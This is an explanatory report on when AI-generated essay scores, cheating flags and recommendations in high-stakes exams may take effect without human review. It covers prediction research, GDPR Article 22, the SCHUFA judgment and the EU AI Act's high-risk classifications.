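# Human review of AI outputs in high-stakes testing: when a score, flag or recommendation may act without a person

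## Kinds of AI output in testing, and what acting without a person means

Human review of AI outputs in testing means that a qualified person considers what an AI system has produced, such as an essay score or a suspicion of cheating, and accepts, changes or rejects it. It matters most in high-stakes assessment, where the result decides something important for the test taker, such as a qualification, a professional licence, a job, a school place or a diagnosis. Testing organisations already use AI to write questions, mark essays and monitor candidates through webcams. The industry has not settled where human oversight has to stay and where organisations can reduce or drop it. Jill Burstein, a measurement scientist at the test maker Duolingo, listed this as an open question in the Association of Test Publishers' *Assessment in 2040* (2026), a collection of individual views from the field.

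This report uses an invented exam as its running example. A licensing board examines 20,000 candidates. Each candidate writes one essay, which is marked from 0 to 100, and anyone who scores below 60 fails and cannot practise. Candidates sit the exam at home while software monitors them for signs of cheating, and an AI system estimates the mark for each essay. At ten minutes per essay, examiners would need about 3,300 hours to read every essay once, so the board has a reason to let some AI outputs stand without human review.

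### The six stages of a test

In *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, Lorié and Dadey (2026) divide the life of a test into six stages. They had US statewide school tests in mind, but the stages fit a licensing exam with little change. In practice, developers move back and forth between the stages.

Developers begin with the construct, which is the knowledge, skill or trait they want the test to measure. For the licensing board, it might be the ability to analyse a client's problem and justify a course of action in writing. A language model can draft a specification of the construct from professional standards and syllabuses. Lorié and Dadey know of no large-scale programme that uses AI this way yet.

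AI also writes test questions, reading passages, and wrong answers for multiple-choice items. The quality varies a good deal. In studies that Lorié and Dadey collect, expert reviewers for the Duolingo English Test kept 454 of 789 machine-written reading passages with their questions in one project, and 725 of 900 listening tasks in another.

Developers then try the new questions out on real test takers to learn how hard each one is and whether it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They also equate the new questions, which means placing them on the existing scale so that it takes as much skill to earn a 60 this year as it did last year. A model can predict a question's difficulty from its wording before anyone has answered it. Lorié and Dadey consider such predictions useful for planning but too inaccurate to replace answers from people.

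During test administration, the typical AI output is a cheating flag or a probability of cheating. Many systems apply simple rules, such as raising an alert when a second face appears on camera. Newer models could combine eye movements, keystrokes and speech into one estimate. Researchers have found that monitoring systems can penalise people for their skin tone, the way they move or the room behind them. Lorié and Dadey want such systems to alert human supervisors, who would make any binding findings.

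A scoring engine estimates the mark an expert would give an essay. Developers usually train it on essays that people have already marked. Testing programmes were using such engines some two decades ago, in large part because of cost. Scoring the state samples in reading and mathematics for the main US national school assessment costs $2.5 million, or about $8 a student.

Reporting turns results into words that someone can act on. An AI system might write each failing candidate an explanation of what went wrong, or recommend a remedial course. Lorié and Dadey worry about a school version of this, in which software generates recommendations directly from pupils' answers and sends them to teachers, who cannot see how the software arrived at them.

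Outputs from the early stages are not about any particular candidate. A defective question that nobody catches reaches all 20,000 people, whereas a wrong essay score affects one. This difference affects where a board should put its review points, the fixed places in the process where a named, qualified person must accept, change or reject an output.

### Validity, reliability and fairness

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference work of three American professional bodies, defines validity as the degree to which evidence supports what people take a score to mean and what they do with it. Shepard (2016) stresses that this definition treats meaning and use as one idea, not two steps. Evidence that an essay score is good enough to tell a student what to practise therefore does not show that it is good enough to refuse somebody a licence. The current edition dates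 from 2014. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), one of the three bodies, reported in its *President’s Message* (2026) that a revision was on track for public comment in the early autumn.

Reliability means that the same candidate would get about the same mark on another day, with another question or from another marker. Trained human markers often disagree, so a mark depends partly on who gave it. A deterministic scoring engine gives identical essays identical marks, but it can also make the same mistake on 20,000 essays.

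Testing specialists have never agreed on one definition of fairness. *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning* (Johnson, 2025), a statement of principles from the American test maker ETS, offers a workable one for scoring: an algorithm should not favour one group over another beyond what differences in the construct (what the test is meant to measure) might explain. Average scores may therefore differ between groups, but two candidates who write equally well should get the same mark, whatever their background.

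### Predictions and instructions

For one of the 20,000 candidates, the scoring engine estimates an essay score of 58. The monitoring software estimates a 0.83 probability that she cheated and displays an instruction to void her result.

The 58 and the 0.83 are predictive outputs, estimates of something not yet known. "Void the result" is a prescriptive output because it names an action to take. Johnson quotes an OECD definition of AI that lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs. The machine-written questions are content. Recommendations and decisions are both prescriptive, but only a recommendation still needs somebody to carry out the action.

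Prediction and prescription are worth keeping apart because they go wrong in different ways. The board can check the estimated score of 58 by giving the essay to expert examiners. If they agree on 66, the estimate was eight marks too low. The 0.83 probability is harder to check, since the board may never learn what happened in the candidate's room, but it is still a claim about the facts. If the software's probabilities are accurate, about 17 in every 100 candidates with that figure are honest.

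No fact of that kind settles whether to void the result. A board that fully accepts the 0.83 could still watch the recording, ask the candidate for an explanation or offer her a resit. Choosing among these requires a view about how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose, to keep it simple, that the board can only void the result or let it stand. Write *p* for the probability of cheating, *H* for the harm of voiding an honest candidate's result and *C* for the harm of letting a cheat through. Voiding does less harm on average when

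*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *C*).

If the board thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and this candidate loses her result. If it thinks wronging an honest candidate is nine times worse than the other mistake, the threshold is 0.9 and she keeps her result, though the recording and the probability are the same. Software that recommends voiding a result has such a ratio built in, even if nobody at the board chose it. A recommendation therefore needs its own supporting evidence, in addition to evidence that the underlying prediction is accurate.

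### How a fixed rule turns a score into an action

The board fails any candidate who scores below 60, and its results software applies that rule as soon as the essay score of 58 arrives. The candidate fails and the board refuses her a licence, even though the score came with no instruction and a supplier could truthfully tell the board that its scoring engine recommends nothing. She would have passed if the engine's estimate had been two marks higher.

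The same thing happens wherever a threshold or ranking is applied to an estimate. An employer who interviews only the fifty highest-scoring applicants has rejected the fifty-first, even though no software output a rejection. A clinic that offers a full assessment only to people above a certain screening score has made a decision about everyone below it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a similarly broad view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers systems that run on predefined rules as well as those that use AI, and it treats automated scoring as already a form of decision-making. One of its examples is from 2020, when Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school exam grades based on schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades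 than their teachers had predicted. The algorithm produced a statistical estimate, which became an action because students received it as their grade. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

A supplier's name for an output is a poor guide to what it does. Anyone sorting the board's outputs has to trace each one through every automatic rule until it reaches either a human reviewer or the candidate.

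### What has happened before a person looks

An AI output acts without a person when it takes effect on a candidate before any qualified person has considered that candidate's case. The usual terms, human in the loop, human on the loop and full automation, differ in what has happened to the candidate before a person looks.

| Arrangement | What has happened to the candidate | The essay scored 58 |
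|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Nothing yet. A person must approve the output, or every output of its kind, before it takes effect. | An examiner reads the essay and confirms or changes the mark before the board issues it. |
| Human on the loop | The output has taken effect. A person watches the system and can step in. | The fail notice goes out. A supervisor follows the pass rate and can halt the run. |
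| Full automation | The output has taken effect, and nobody is watching. | The fail notice goes out. Someone reads the essay if the candidate complains, and otherwise no one does. |

Other writers define these terms differently, which causes confusion. *Human Agency and Oversight* quotes the European Union's expert group on AI, which defined human in the loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle and added that this is often "neither possible nor desirable". Being able to intervene is a weaker requirement than the table's, which is that a person must approve. An examiner who could have opened the essay but didn't would meet the expert group's definition but not the table's.

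Lorié and Dadey go further. They count automated scoring as having several expert humans in the loop, because experts choose the sample essays, mark the set that trains the engine and run quality checks. The engine would be much worse without this work, but none of it involves reading this candidate's essay. Her 58 therefore acts without a person, as defined here. She would want to know whether anyone read her essay, and a board that tells her humans were in the loop has not told her that.

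Whether a mixed system acts without a person depends on the case. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, reserve human-on-the-loop oversight for low-risk work. Their example is software that handles reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes the ones it cannot resolve to people. An exam board could mark essays the same way, with a rule that sends some to an examiner and makes the machine's mark final for the rest. This approach, called routing, puts a person in the loop only for the essays sent on, so a single label for the whole system would mislead whichever group of candidates it did not describe.

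Spot checks raise a similar problem. A board that rereads a random 5% of essays after it has issued results will learn something about its scoring engine and may catch a pattern of errors. But no person reads the other 95%, and as the EDPS points out, the harm may already have happened by the time a reviewer finds a mistake.

In the same Association of Test Publishers collection, Tim Burnett, who founded the Test Community Network, borrows a different scale from driverless cars. Assessment may go "hands off", then "eyes off", then "brain off", as people hand over the mechanics, then most of the checking, and finally the expert judgement. The scale measures how much work is left for the examiner, but it does not necessarily show whether a person approves a result before the candidate receives it. In an entirely hands-off exam, software can draft every question and mark, but an examiner may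 still have to approve each result before it is issued.

A single output can also have more than one effect. Suppose the monitoring software pauses the candidate's session, and the board then withholds her result until an investigator watches the recording and clears her a month later. A person decided whether to void her result, but the pause and the delay took effect without human review. She may have lost her train of thought and a month's pay as a licensed practitioner. The board has to ask separately, for each effect, whether the output may act without a person.

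The definition also requires that a person "considered" the case. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes oversight as assessing a system's outputs and, where necessary, overriding, suspending or disregarding them. An investigator who opens the file, sees 0.83 and clicks "confirm" has done none of this. The EDPS's 2025 paper uses the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations. Its example is a risk tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool in practice. Where people rely that heavily on recommendations, the EDPS says organisations should presume that the system is operating on its own. By that standard, a signature on the file does not show that a person considered the candidate's case.

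## Why a qualified person should decide, and the case that people decide worse

People who want a qualified person to consider each candidate's case usually give four reasons: somebody must answer for the decision, the candidate must be able to contest it, her case may be unlike any the system has processed before, and a mark should rest on an expert's understanding of what she wrote. These reasons justify quite different amounts of human work. They must also be weighed against about seventy years of research in which experts often predicted less accurately than simple formulas.

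### Someone must answer for the decision

In *Ethical AI for language assessment*, Galaczi and Pastorino-Campos (2025) compared AI principles from governments, test makers and international bodies and drew up ten of their own. On human control of technology, they quote the view that people may err, "but they alone can shoulder responsibility for mistakes". A board can retrain or dismiss an examiner, and a court can order a board to pay compensation, but nobody can hold a scoring engine responsible in these ways.

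A person can be responsible for the results without reading every essay. Galaczi and Pastorino-Campos want outcomes to be attributable to people, and organisations to document who is responsible for each part of a system. A chief examiner could meet both demands by approving the engine before the exam, monitoring its results and having the authority to stop it. Multiple-choice exams already work this way. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, points out that experts apply their judgement when they write a multiple-choice question and its answer key. Any person or machine that can read the answer sheet can then do the marking. If the key is wrong, the board is responsible, even though nobody looked at each sheet.

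Requiring a person to sign off every case can make it harder to tell who is responsible for an error, since a signature does not show that anyone considered the case. If a board expects an examiner to approve sixty results an hour, the examiner takes the blame for errors that were almost impossible to catch at the pace the board set.

The accountability argument is stronger when the decision is an accusation. Voiding a candidate's result for cheating is an accusation, unlike giving her a mark of 58, and she can fairly expect that somebody who has looked at the evidence is prepared to make it and defend it.

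*Human-centred AI*, by Spiby, Felice and colleagues at the British Council, goes further. They want people to be able to override automated outputs and to "sign off decisions in high-stakes scenarios", which would include every pass and fail on the licensing exam. Their reason is that people who stay on top of decisions keep control and limit any dehumanising effects. This is a statement of values, and they offer no evidence that signing off has these effects. Their accountability principle requires only that a person be responsible for monitoring and operating the system.

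### The candidate must be able to contest it

A candidate who thinks her score is wrong needs a reason she can dispute and a person who can change the score. Galaczi and Pastorino-Campos say that anyone affected by an automated decision should be able to request review by a human auditor. Review on request requires an examiner only for the candidates who ask. Williamson reports a continuing debate about whether human review should be the default or happen only when someone contests a decision.

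The argument that an examiner can explain a mark and a machine can't is weaker than it sounds. As Williamson notes, psychologists have long accepted that people cannot fully and faithfully explain how they reach decisions, and the reasoning a language model prints may not match how it reached its answer either. An examiner can still defend a mark by pointing to passages in the essay and criteria in the mark scheme. A language model can write the same kind of defence, and the candidate can check either one against her essay. But she also needs someone with the authority to change the mark if her reply is convincing, and only the board can give anyone that authority.

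Review on request leaves many errors uncorrected. The candidate doesn't know that expert examiners would have given her essay 66, so she may never ask for a review. Candidates whom the engine wrongly passes have no reason to complain, and their future clients won't know about the error. A board that relies on complaints will mostly hear about candidates who were wrongly failed, and from those most confident about challenging the board.

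### Unusual cases fall outside what the system has learned

A typical scoring engine learns from marked essays, so it has little to go on if a candidate solves the client's problem by a sound route that nobody in the training set took. An examiner can work out whether the route is sound. In research that Williamson describes, examiners could simply match a good conventional answer to the mark scheme, but they had to scrutinise one that was long or unexpected.

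A study by Vafa and colleagues (2024) illustrates the worry about machines. Their models found routes through New York City very successfully, but did substantially worse when the researchers introduced detours. The models had not built a valid map of the streets, which nobody could have known from their results on ordinary journeys. Those models are old, and newer ones may cope with detours, but a board still cannot tell from any engine's good results on ordinary essays how it will mark a kind of essay that the board never tested.

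Examiners also have some trouble marking strange essays. Powers and colleagues (2001) asked 27 writing experts to compose essays that would trick a scoring engine into marking them too high or too low. Two human raters gave the same mark to only 52% of these essays. Their marks still correlated at 0.82, so they ranked the essays in much the same order.

This argument justifies having a person decide the unusual cases, provided the board can find them. The engine may fail to identify an original essay as unusual, and Williamson warns that a language model's reported confidence is not always a reliable guide to its accuracy.

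### An expert understands the answer

In 2013 ETS described human raters as people who "understand both the content and the quality of writing". Machines then differed sharply from such raters. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation ran a public competition for essay-scoring software, and one of the leading entrants, a glacier scientist called Martin O'Leary, told Reuters that the number of commas was "a very strong predictor of score". Software that counts commas may agree with examiners quite well without being able to tell sound advice to a client from bad advice that is well punctuated.

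Williamson develops the same thought, arguing that even weak markers can understand the sentences in front of them and fall back on that understanding. She defines academic judgement as a cognitive activity about someone else's cognition, and concludes that no AI system of the time exercised it, though her evidence runs only to 2025. Because her case rests partly on this definition, a more accurate machine would not necessarily refute it.

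A board can test whether the engine's marks depend on an essay's content without settling that dispute. It could reverse the advice in a passing essay, keeping the length and vocabulary the same, and see whether the mark falls. It could then rewrite a sound essay in plainer words and see whether the mark stays the same. Williamson cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which swapping a word for a synonym affected a model's performance. Current models can follow a long argument and identify the step where it fails, so it is no longer true in general that machines respond only to the surface features of a text, though it may still be true of a particular engine on a particular exam.

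An examiner who can understand an essay does not always do so. Length is quick to judge and tends to go with quality, so two tired examiners who both rely on it will agree with each other even if neither has understood the essay. Some answers also take less understanding to mark than others. If the answer to a science question is "oxygen", the marker only has to recognise the word and perhaps decide which misspellings to accept. The argument from understanding is much stronger for the licensing board's essay, where the marker has to decide whether a course of action makes sense.

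### How often trained examiners disagree

Even if a person marked every essay, candidates would not get a definite mark, because human raters often disagree. In the Hewlett competition, which used essays from six American state testing programmes, two human raters gave exactly the same mark between 28% and 76% of the time, depending on the question. Agreement was lowest on the longest marking scales. Ramineni and colleagues (2012) studied 252 essay questions from the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, and found that two trained raters agreed exactly on just under 60% of essays.

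Ofqual's *Marking Consistency Metrics* (2018) estimated the chance that a student taking a whole qualification in England received the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' marks would have produced. The chance was 96% in a mathematics qualification but 52% in one combining English language and literature. Most students who missed the definitive grade were one grade away from it. A licensing exam with one pass mark will misclassify a smaller share of its candidates, because most of them score far from that mark.

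Disagreement between examiners matters a great deal for candidates near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60, and many experts' marks for an essay would average 58. If individual examiners' marks follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 5, a single examiner has about a 34% chance of giving 60 or more. The candidate's licence then depends partly on who marks her essay. Averaging two examiners' marks lowers the chance only to about 29%.

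The public seems to forgive this sort of error. Newton (2023), whom Williamson quotes, argues that people accept exams as an alternative to bribery and nepotism, so they resent bias much more than random error, which involves no favouritism. That may explain why unreliable human marking causes less outrage than a biased algorithm, though this tolerance doesn't make human marks any more accurate.

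### Experts against formulas

The strongest objection to human decisions comes from psychology. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, somebody thinks about the information or discusses it with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, also called statistical, an equation or other fixed procedure produces the answer. An admissions tutor predicts clinically if they read an applicant's test scores and interview ratings and form an impression, and mechanically if they add the scores up.

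In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies that compared experts' predictions with statistical ones. He found 16 to 20, depending on how strictly one counted, on outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better.

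The meta-analysis *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons of expert and mechanical prediction in human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two were roughly level in the rest. The advantage of mechanical prediction remained even when the experts were more experienced.

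The closest evidence to high-stakes testing comes from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), which pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. Each study compared a formula's predictions with experts' predictions of the same outcome. With one partial exception, the paper excluded comparisons in which the formula used information the experts lacked, and in many cases the experts had more information. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and what later happened.

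| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For an employer who hires three applicants in ten, Kuncel and colleagues estimate that having experts rather than a formula combine the information about applicants can lose a quarter of the improvement in hiring that the selection system brings. Neither method predicts job performance very well, though. The formula accounts for about 19% of the differences in performance between people, and the experts for about 8% (these figures are the squared correlations). The results also varied, and in one study of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated with later achievement at 0.74, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

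Experts predict less accurately than equations mainly because they are inconsistent. An assessor might give great weight to one applicant's work history and very little to the next applicant's, even though the two histories are equally informative. Researchers have fitted an equation to the weights an expert used on average in past judgements, then applied it to the same cases. Kuncel and colleagues report that the equation consistently predicts better than the expert it was based on. The part of the expert's judgement that the equation misses typically adds little or nothing to accuracy, although departures from the usual weighting could in principle reflect real insight.

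Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) call these findings robust in personnel and educational selection, but note that practitioners and policy makers rarely use mechanical rules.

### How far the finding applies to exams

The research is about combining information, whereas an examiner marking an essay is mostly gathering it. Many of the formulas that Kuncel and colleagues studied used ratings from interviews and assessment-centre exercises, which people had to conduct and score. People turned out to be good at collecting information but poor at combining it. If the licensing board added an interview and a practical exercise, its examiners could rate each part, but a fixed rule should combine the ratings, rather than a panel taking an "overall view" of each candidate at the end.

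Essays also lack an independent outcome to check marks against. Researchers can compare an expert's and a formula's judgments of job applicants with how the people hired later perform, but they usually have to judge an essay mark against the opinions of other experts. An engine may match the average of many examiners more closely than any one examiner does, and that would be a good reason to use it. But if examiners as a group undervalue a certain style of argument, an engine trained on their marks will probably do the same, and its high agreement with them will not reveal the problem.

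Modern AI may also lack the consistency that made formulas better than human judges. A language model can give the same essay different marks on different runs, and Williamson cites tests from 2025 that found such variation even at the setting meant to minimise it. Before a board relies on the case for formulas, it should have its engine mark the same essays several times and measure how much the marks vary.

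### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. An equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg.

The fact is too rare for the equation to include, but it is easy to verify and almost settles the matter. Similarly, an exam upload may have cut off the last page of an essay, or the second face that the monitoring software detected may belong to a sign-language interpreter the board had approved.

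Most reasons for overruling a formula are far weaker than this. Suppose a decision has two possible outcomes, such as pass and fail, and a formula gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer notices some fact about a candidate that is *r* times as common among the formula's errors as among its correct decisions. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling the formula helps on average only when

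*r* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

If a formula is wrong 10% of the time, a fact justifies overriding it only if that fact is more than nine times as common among the formula's errors as among its correct decisions. If the formula is wrong 2% of the time, the fact has to be more than 49 times as common. A reviewer therefore needs a stronger reason to override a more accurate formula. A broken leg easily meets this standard. It's hard to believe that an applicant's unusual career or moving personal statement does, even if it seems just as telling, because it would have to be at least nine times as common among people the formula wrongly rejected as among those it rightly rejected. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the board can require less evidence to correct the worse kind.

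Leli and Filskov (1984) found the pattern in psychological assessment. They had clinicians diagnose progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence test results. A statistical rule was right in 83% of new cases, while experienced clinicians were right in 58%. When the clinicians could also see the rule's answer, they improved to 75%, so they would have done better by always following it.

Kuncel and colleagues suggest that experts pay too much attention to whatever stands out, and every file contains something distinctive. Experts also get little correction, since an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. A board can reduce the temptation to override by listing in advance the facts that justify doing so. Software can then check for some of these facts automatically. For example, once the board knows that uploads sometimes lose a page, software can look for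 missing pages in all 20,000 essays, without relying on a reviewer to notice them.

### When people and AI decide together

Giving the examiner the engine's output, as a compromise, may lead to worse decisions than using the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision.

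How well people and AI did together depended a lot on which was better to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another on identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People who were better than the AI also seem to have been better at judging when to trust it.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI in them is well behind today's. In a later trial with 92 doctors, Goh and colleagues (2025) found that access to GPT-4, also now an old model, raised scores on patient-care decisions by 6.5 percentage points. The doctors who had it did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Laux and colleagues (2024), whom Williamson quotes, see "ample support" in the wider research for keeping people in the loop. This is consistent with the result from Vaccaro and colleagues, since people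 using AI may do better than people without it and still do worse than the AI alone. As AI improves, a board can no longer assume that a reviewer will improve accuracy, particularly since people may check a mostly correct output less carefully than they would do the original task.

Combining the engine's mark and the examiner's by formula may work better than using either alone. Suppose the engine's marks scatter around the expert average with a standard deviation of 4, compared with 5 for an examiner, and that their errors are unrelated. Replacing the engine's mark with the examiner's would make the result less accurate. But if the examiner marks the essay without seeing the engine's mark and software averages the two, the standard deviation falls to about 3.2. The gain shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes, as they may well do when the engine was trained on examiners' marks.

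### Which decisions need a person every time

Accountability requires someone with real authority over the scoring system, and contestability requires an examiner for each candidate who asks for one. Neither is a reason for the board to have examiners read all 20,000 essays. The argument from unusual cases justifies having examiners read the essays that look atypical and a sample of the rest, because the method for finding atypical essays will miss some.

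The argument from understanding can justify having a person read every essay only while the board lacks good evidence, from its own questions and candidates, that its engine marks on content. Once the board has that evidence, it needs another reason to have people read every essay, and it may not be able to argue that they mark more accurately than the engine.

Accusations of cheating are different because the candidate's explanation is not in the monitoring data, and it may reveal a rare, checkable fact that ought to overturn the prediction. Someone has to hear it before the board voids her result, however accurate the software is on average. Similarly, a clinician making a psychological diagnosis may have to discover facts that no test covered, even if a formula then weighs them.

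The evidence favours a fixed rule for the final step of adding up marks and applying the pass mark. The board's experts should choose the rule and be accountable for it, and an examiner who wants to depart from it for one candidate should be able to name a rare, decisive fact that the rule doesn't take into account.

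## What the law, regulators and professional codes require

Few of the rules in force in December 2026 require a person to approve every AI output about a candidate. EU data protection law comes close, because it generally forbids leaving an important decision about someone entirely to a computer. Ofqual also comes close, because it does not accept AI as the sole marker of the qualifications it regulates in England. Most other rules only require that people be able to step in, and several do not apply until 2027.

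### How a score can be a decision under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if a candidate doesn't invoke it. The regulation covers exams because a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, as the Court held in 2017. Refusing a candidate a licence has a legal effect. The preamble also includes online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers.

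An organisation may still automate the decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. These exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, as many psychological assessments do.

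The licensing board would struggle to use these exceptions. Consent has to be free, and a candidate who cannot practise without the exam has little choice. Full automation would save the board money, but it would not be strictly necessary, because two dozen examiners could read the 20,000 essays in about four weeks. By contrast, the EU's data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. A board in the EU that wants full automation would do better to look for a national law that authorises it.

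A supplier might reply that it only produces a number and that its customer makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this after a bank refused someone a loan. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that the applicant would repay. It told the applicant in outline how its scores worked but would not disclose how it weighted the information. The Court ruled on the case in December 2023.

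The Court held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability. It also found that the process was solely automated, since software had produced the figure from personal data. The remaining condition was a significant effect on the applicant. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the probability was too low, so the score met this condition even though another company sent the refusal. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

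The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed her no explanation under these rules.

In the licensing exam, no person is involved in either the score of 58 or the automatic fail that follows, so Article 22 applies whether the score or the fail is treated as the decision. The judgment matters more if the board adds an examiner who sees the 58 and confirms it. If examiners almost always confirm failing scores because the engine produced them, the score can count as the decision even though an examiner signs off on it. The same reasoning applies to a cheating probability of 0.83 if investigators void nearly every result above 0.8. The case was about loans, so applying it to exams is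 an inference, but the Court's reasoning does not depend on the score being about credit.

The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", and a board cannot settle the matter by counting how often examiners agree with the engine. Suppose examiners agree with 97 of every 100 failing scores. If they marked the essays without seeing the engine's scores, they did not draw on them, and the agreement only suggests that the engine is accurate. If they saw each score first and spent twenty seconds on each essay, the same agreement rate suggests that the engine's scores determined the results. The board therefore needs records of whether examiners saw the scores before marking and how long they spent on each essay.

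SCHUFA sold scores on its own account. A supplier that scores essays only on the board's instructions is in a different legal position. In that case, the board is responsible for both the score and the resulting failure.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

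### Which tests the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their intended use, and its Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Four of them concern education: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. The employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so they cover hiring tests.

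The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission interprets these entries. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and the examples may still change. Under the draft, software that proposes exam marks is high-risk if the marks count towards a final result, but not if it only gives students feedback for practice. Monitoring an exam for cheating is high-risk, but checking homework for plagiarism is not. A tool that uses IQ tests and psychological reports to recommend a special education placement is high-risk even if staff can override it.

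A system stays on the list even if a person reviews its outputs because, according to the Commission, human involvement cannot change the system's intended purpose. A supplier therefore can't avoid the Act's duties by writing "a human makes the final decision" into its contract.

It is unclear whether the licensing board's engine is high-risk. The education entries apply to systems used in or for educational and vocational training institutions. Under the draft's broad interpretation, this includes adult education and courses that end in a certificate, but a board that examines people without teaching them may not qualify. The employment entry covers recruitment and selection, and a licence is not a job, but under the draft the entry also protects independent professionals where AI controls their access to work. It is safer to assume that the engine is high-risk, particularly if the exam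 completes a course of training.

The Act's education and employment entries do not include clinical diagnosis. Diagnostic software may instead count as a medical device, which the Act treats separately.

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if a person reviews the output. It may cover monitoring software that flags a student as "nervous", or video interview software that rates an applicant's enthusiasm from her expression.

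### The exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6 of the Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for a later assessment. A system that detects such departures also must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. The supplier decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system.

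The examples in this table come from the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page that reproduces the draft guidelines.

| Use of AI | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing marks for an exam that counts | High-risk | It evaluates learning outcomes. |
| Detecting cheating during an exam | High-risk | It monitors students' behaviour in a test. |
| Checking a teacher's exam for errors and ambiguous wording | Exempt | It improves work a person has completed. |
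| Averaging marks using set weights | Exempt | The task is narrow and procedural. |
| Flagging unusual patterns in instructors' marking | Exempt | A person investigates before any mark changes. |
| Suggesting questions for judging a student's readiness for a course | Exempt | It prepares for an assessment by an educator. |
| Matching a test taker to an identity document | Exempt | The task is procedural, and a proctor decides what follows. |

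Scoring an essay would not count as a narrow procedural task, because the draft excludes systems that score or rank the material people will use for a decision. It would not count as preparation for an assessment either, because a system doing that may give the assessor general information, such as the relevant rules, but may not evaluate the case at hand.

The exemptions also don't apply if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. The Commission expects many educational systems to do this. The draft treats a combination of programs as one system when their joint output materially influences the decision, so a supplier can't gain an exemption by splitting its product into, for example, a scoring engine and a program that only averages the engine's estimates and applies the pass mark.

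One exemption in the Commission's draft guidelines is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. A proctor watching an online test suspects a student of copying and asks an AI system to confirm or deny it. The system compares the student's keystrokes and mouse movements with known cases of cheating and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The draft treats this as improving a completed human activity. But the proctor has only formed a suspicion, and the system evaluates the student's behaviour, which looks like profiling under the draft's own definition. A testing organisation would be unwise to base its monitoring on this example until the Commission finalises the guidelines.

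### What human oversight the AI Act requires

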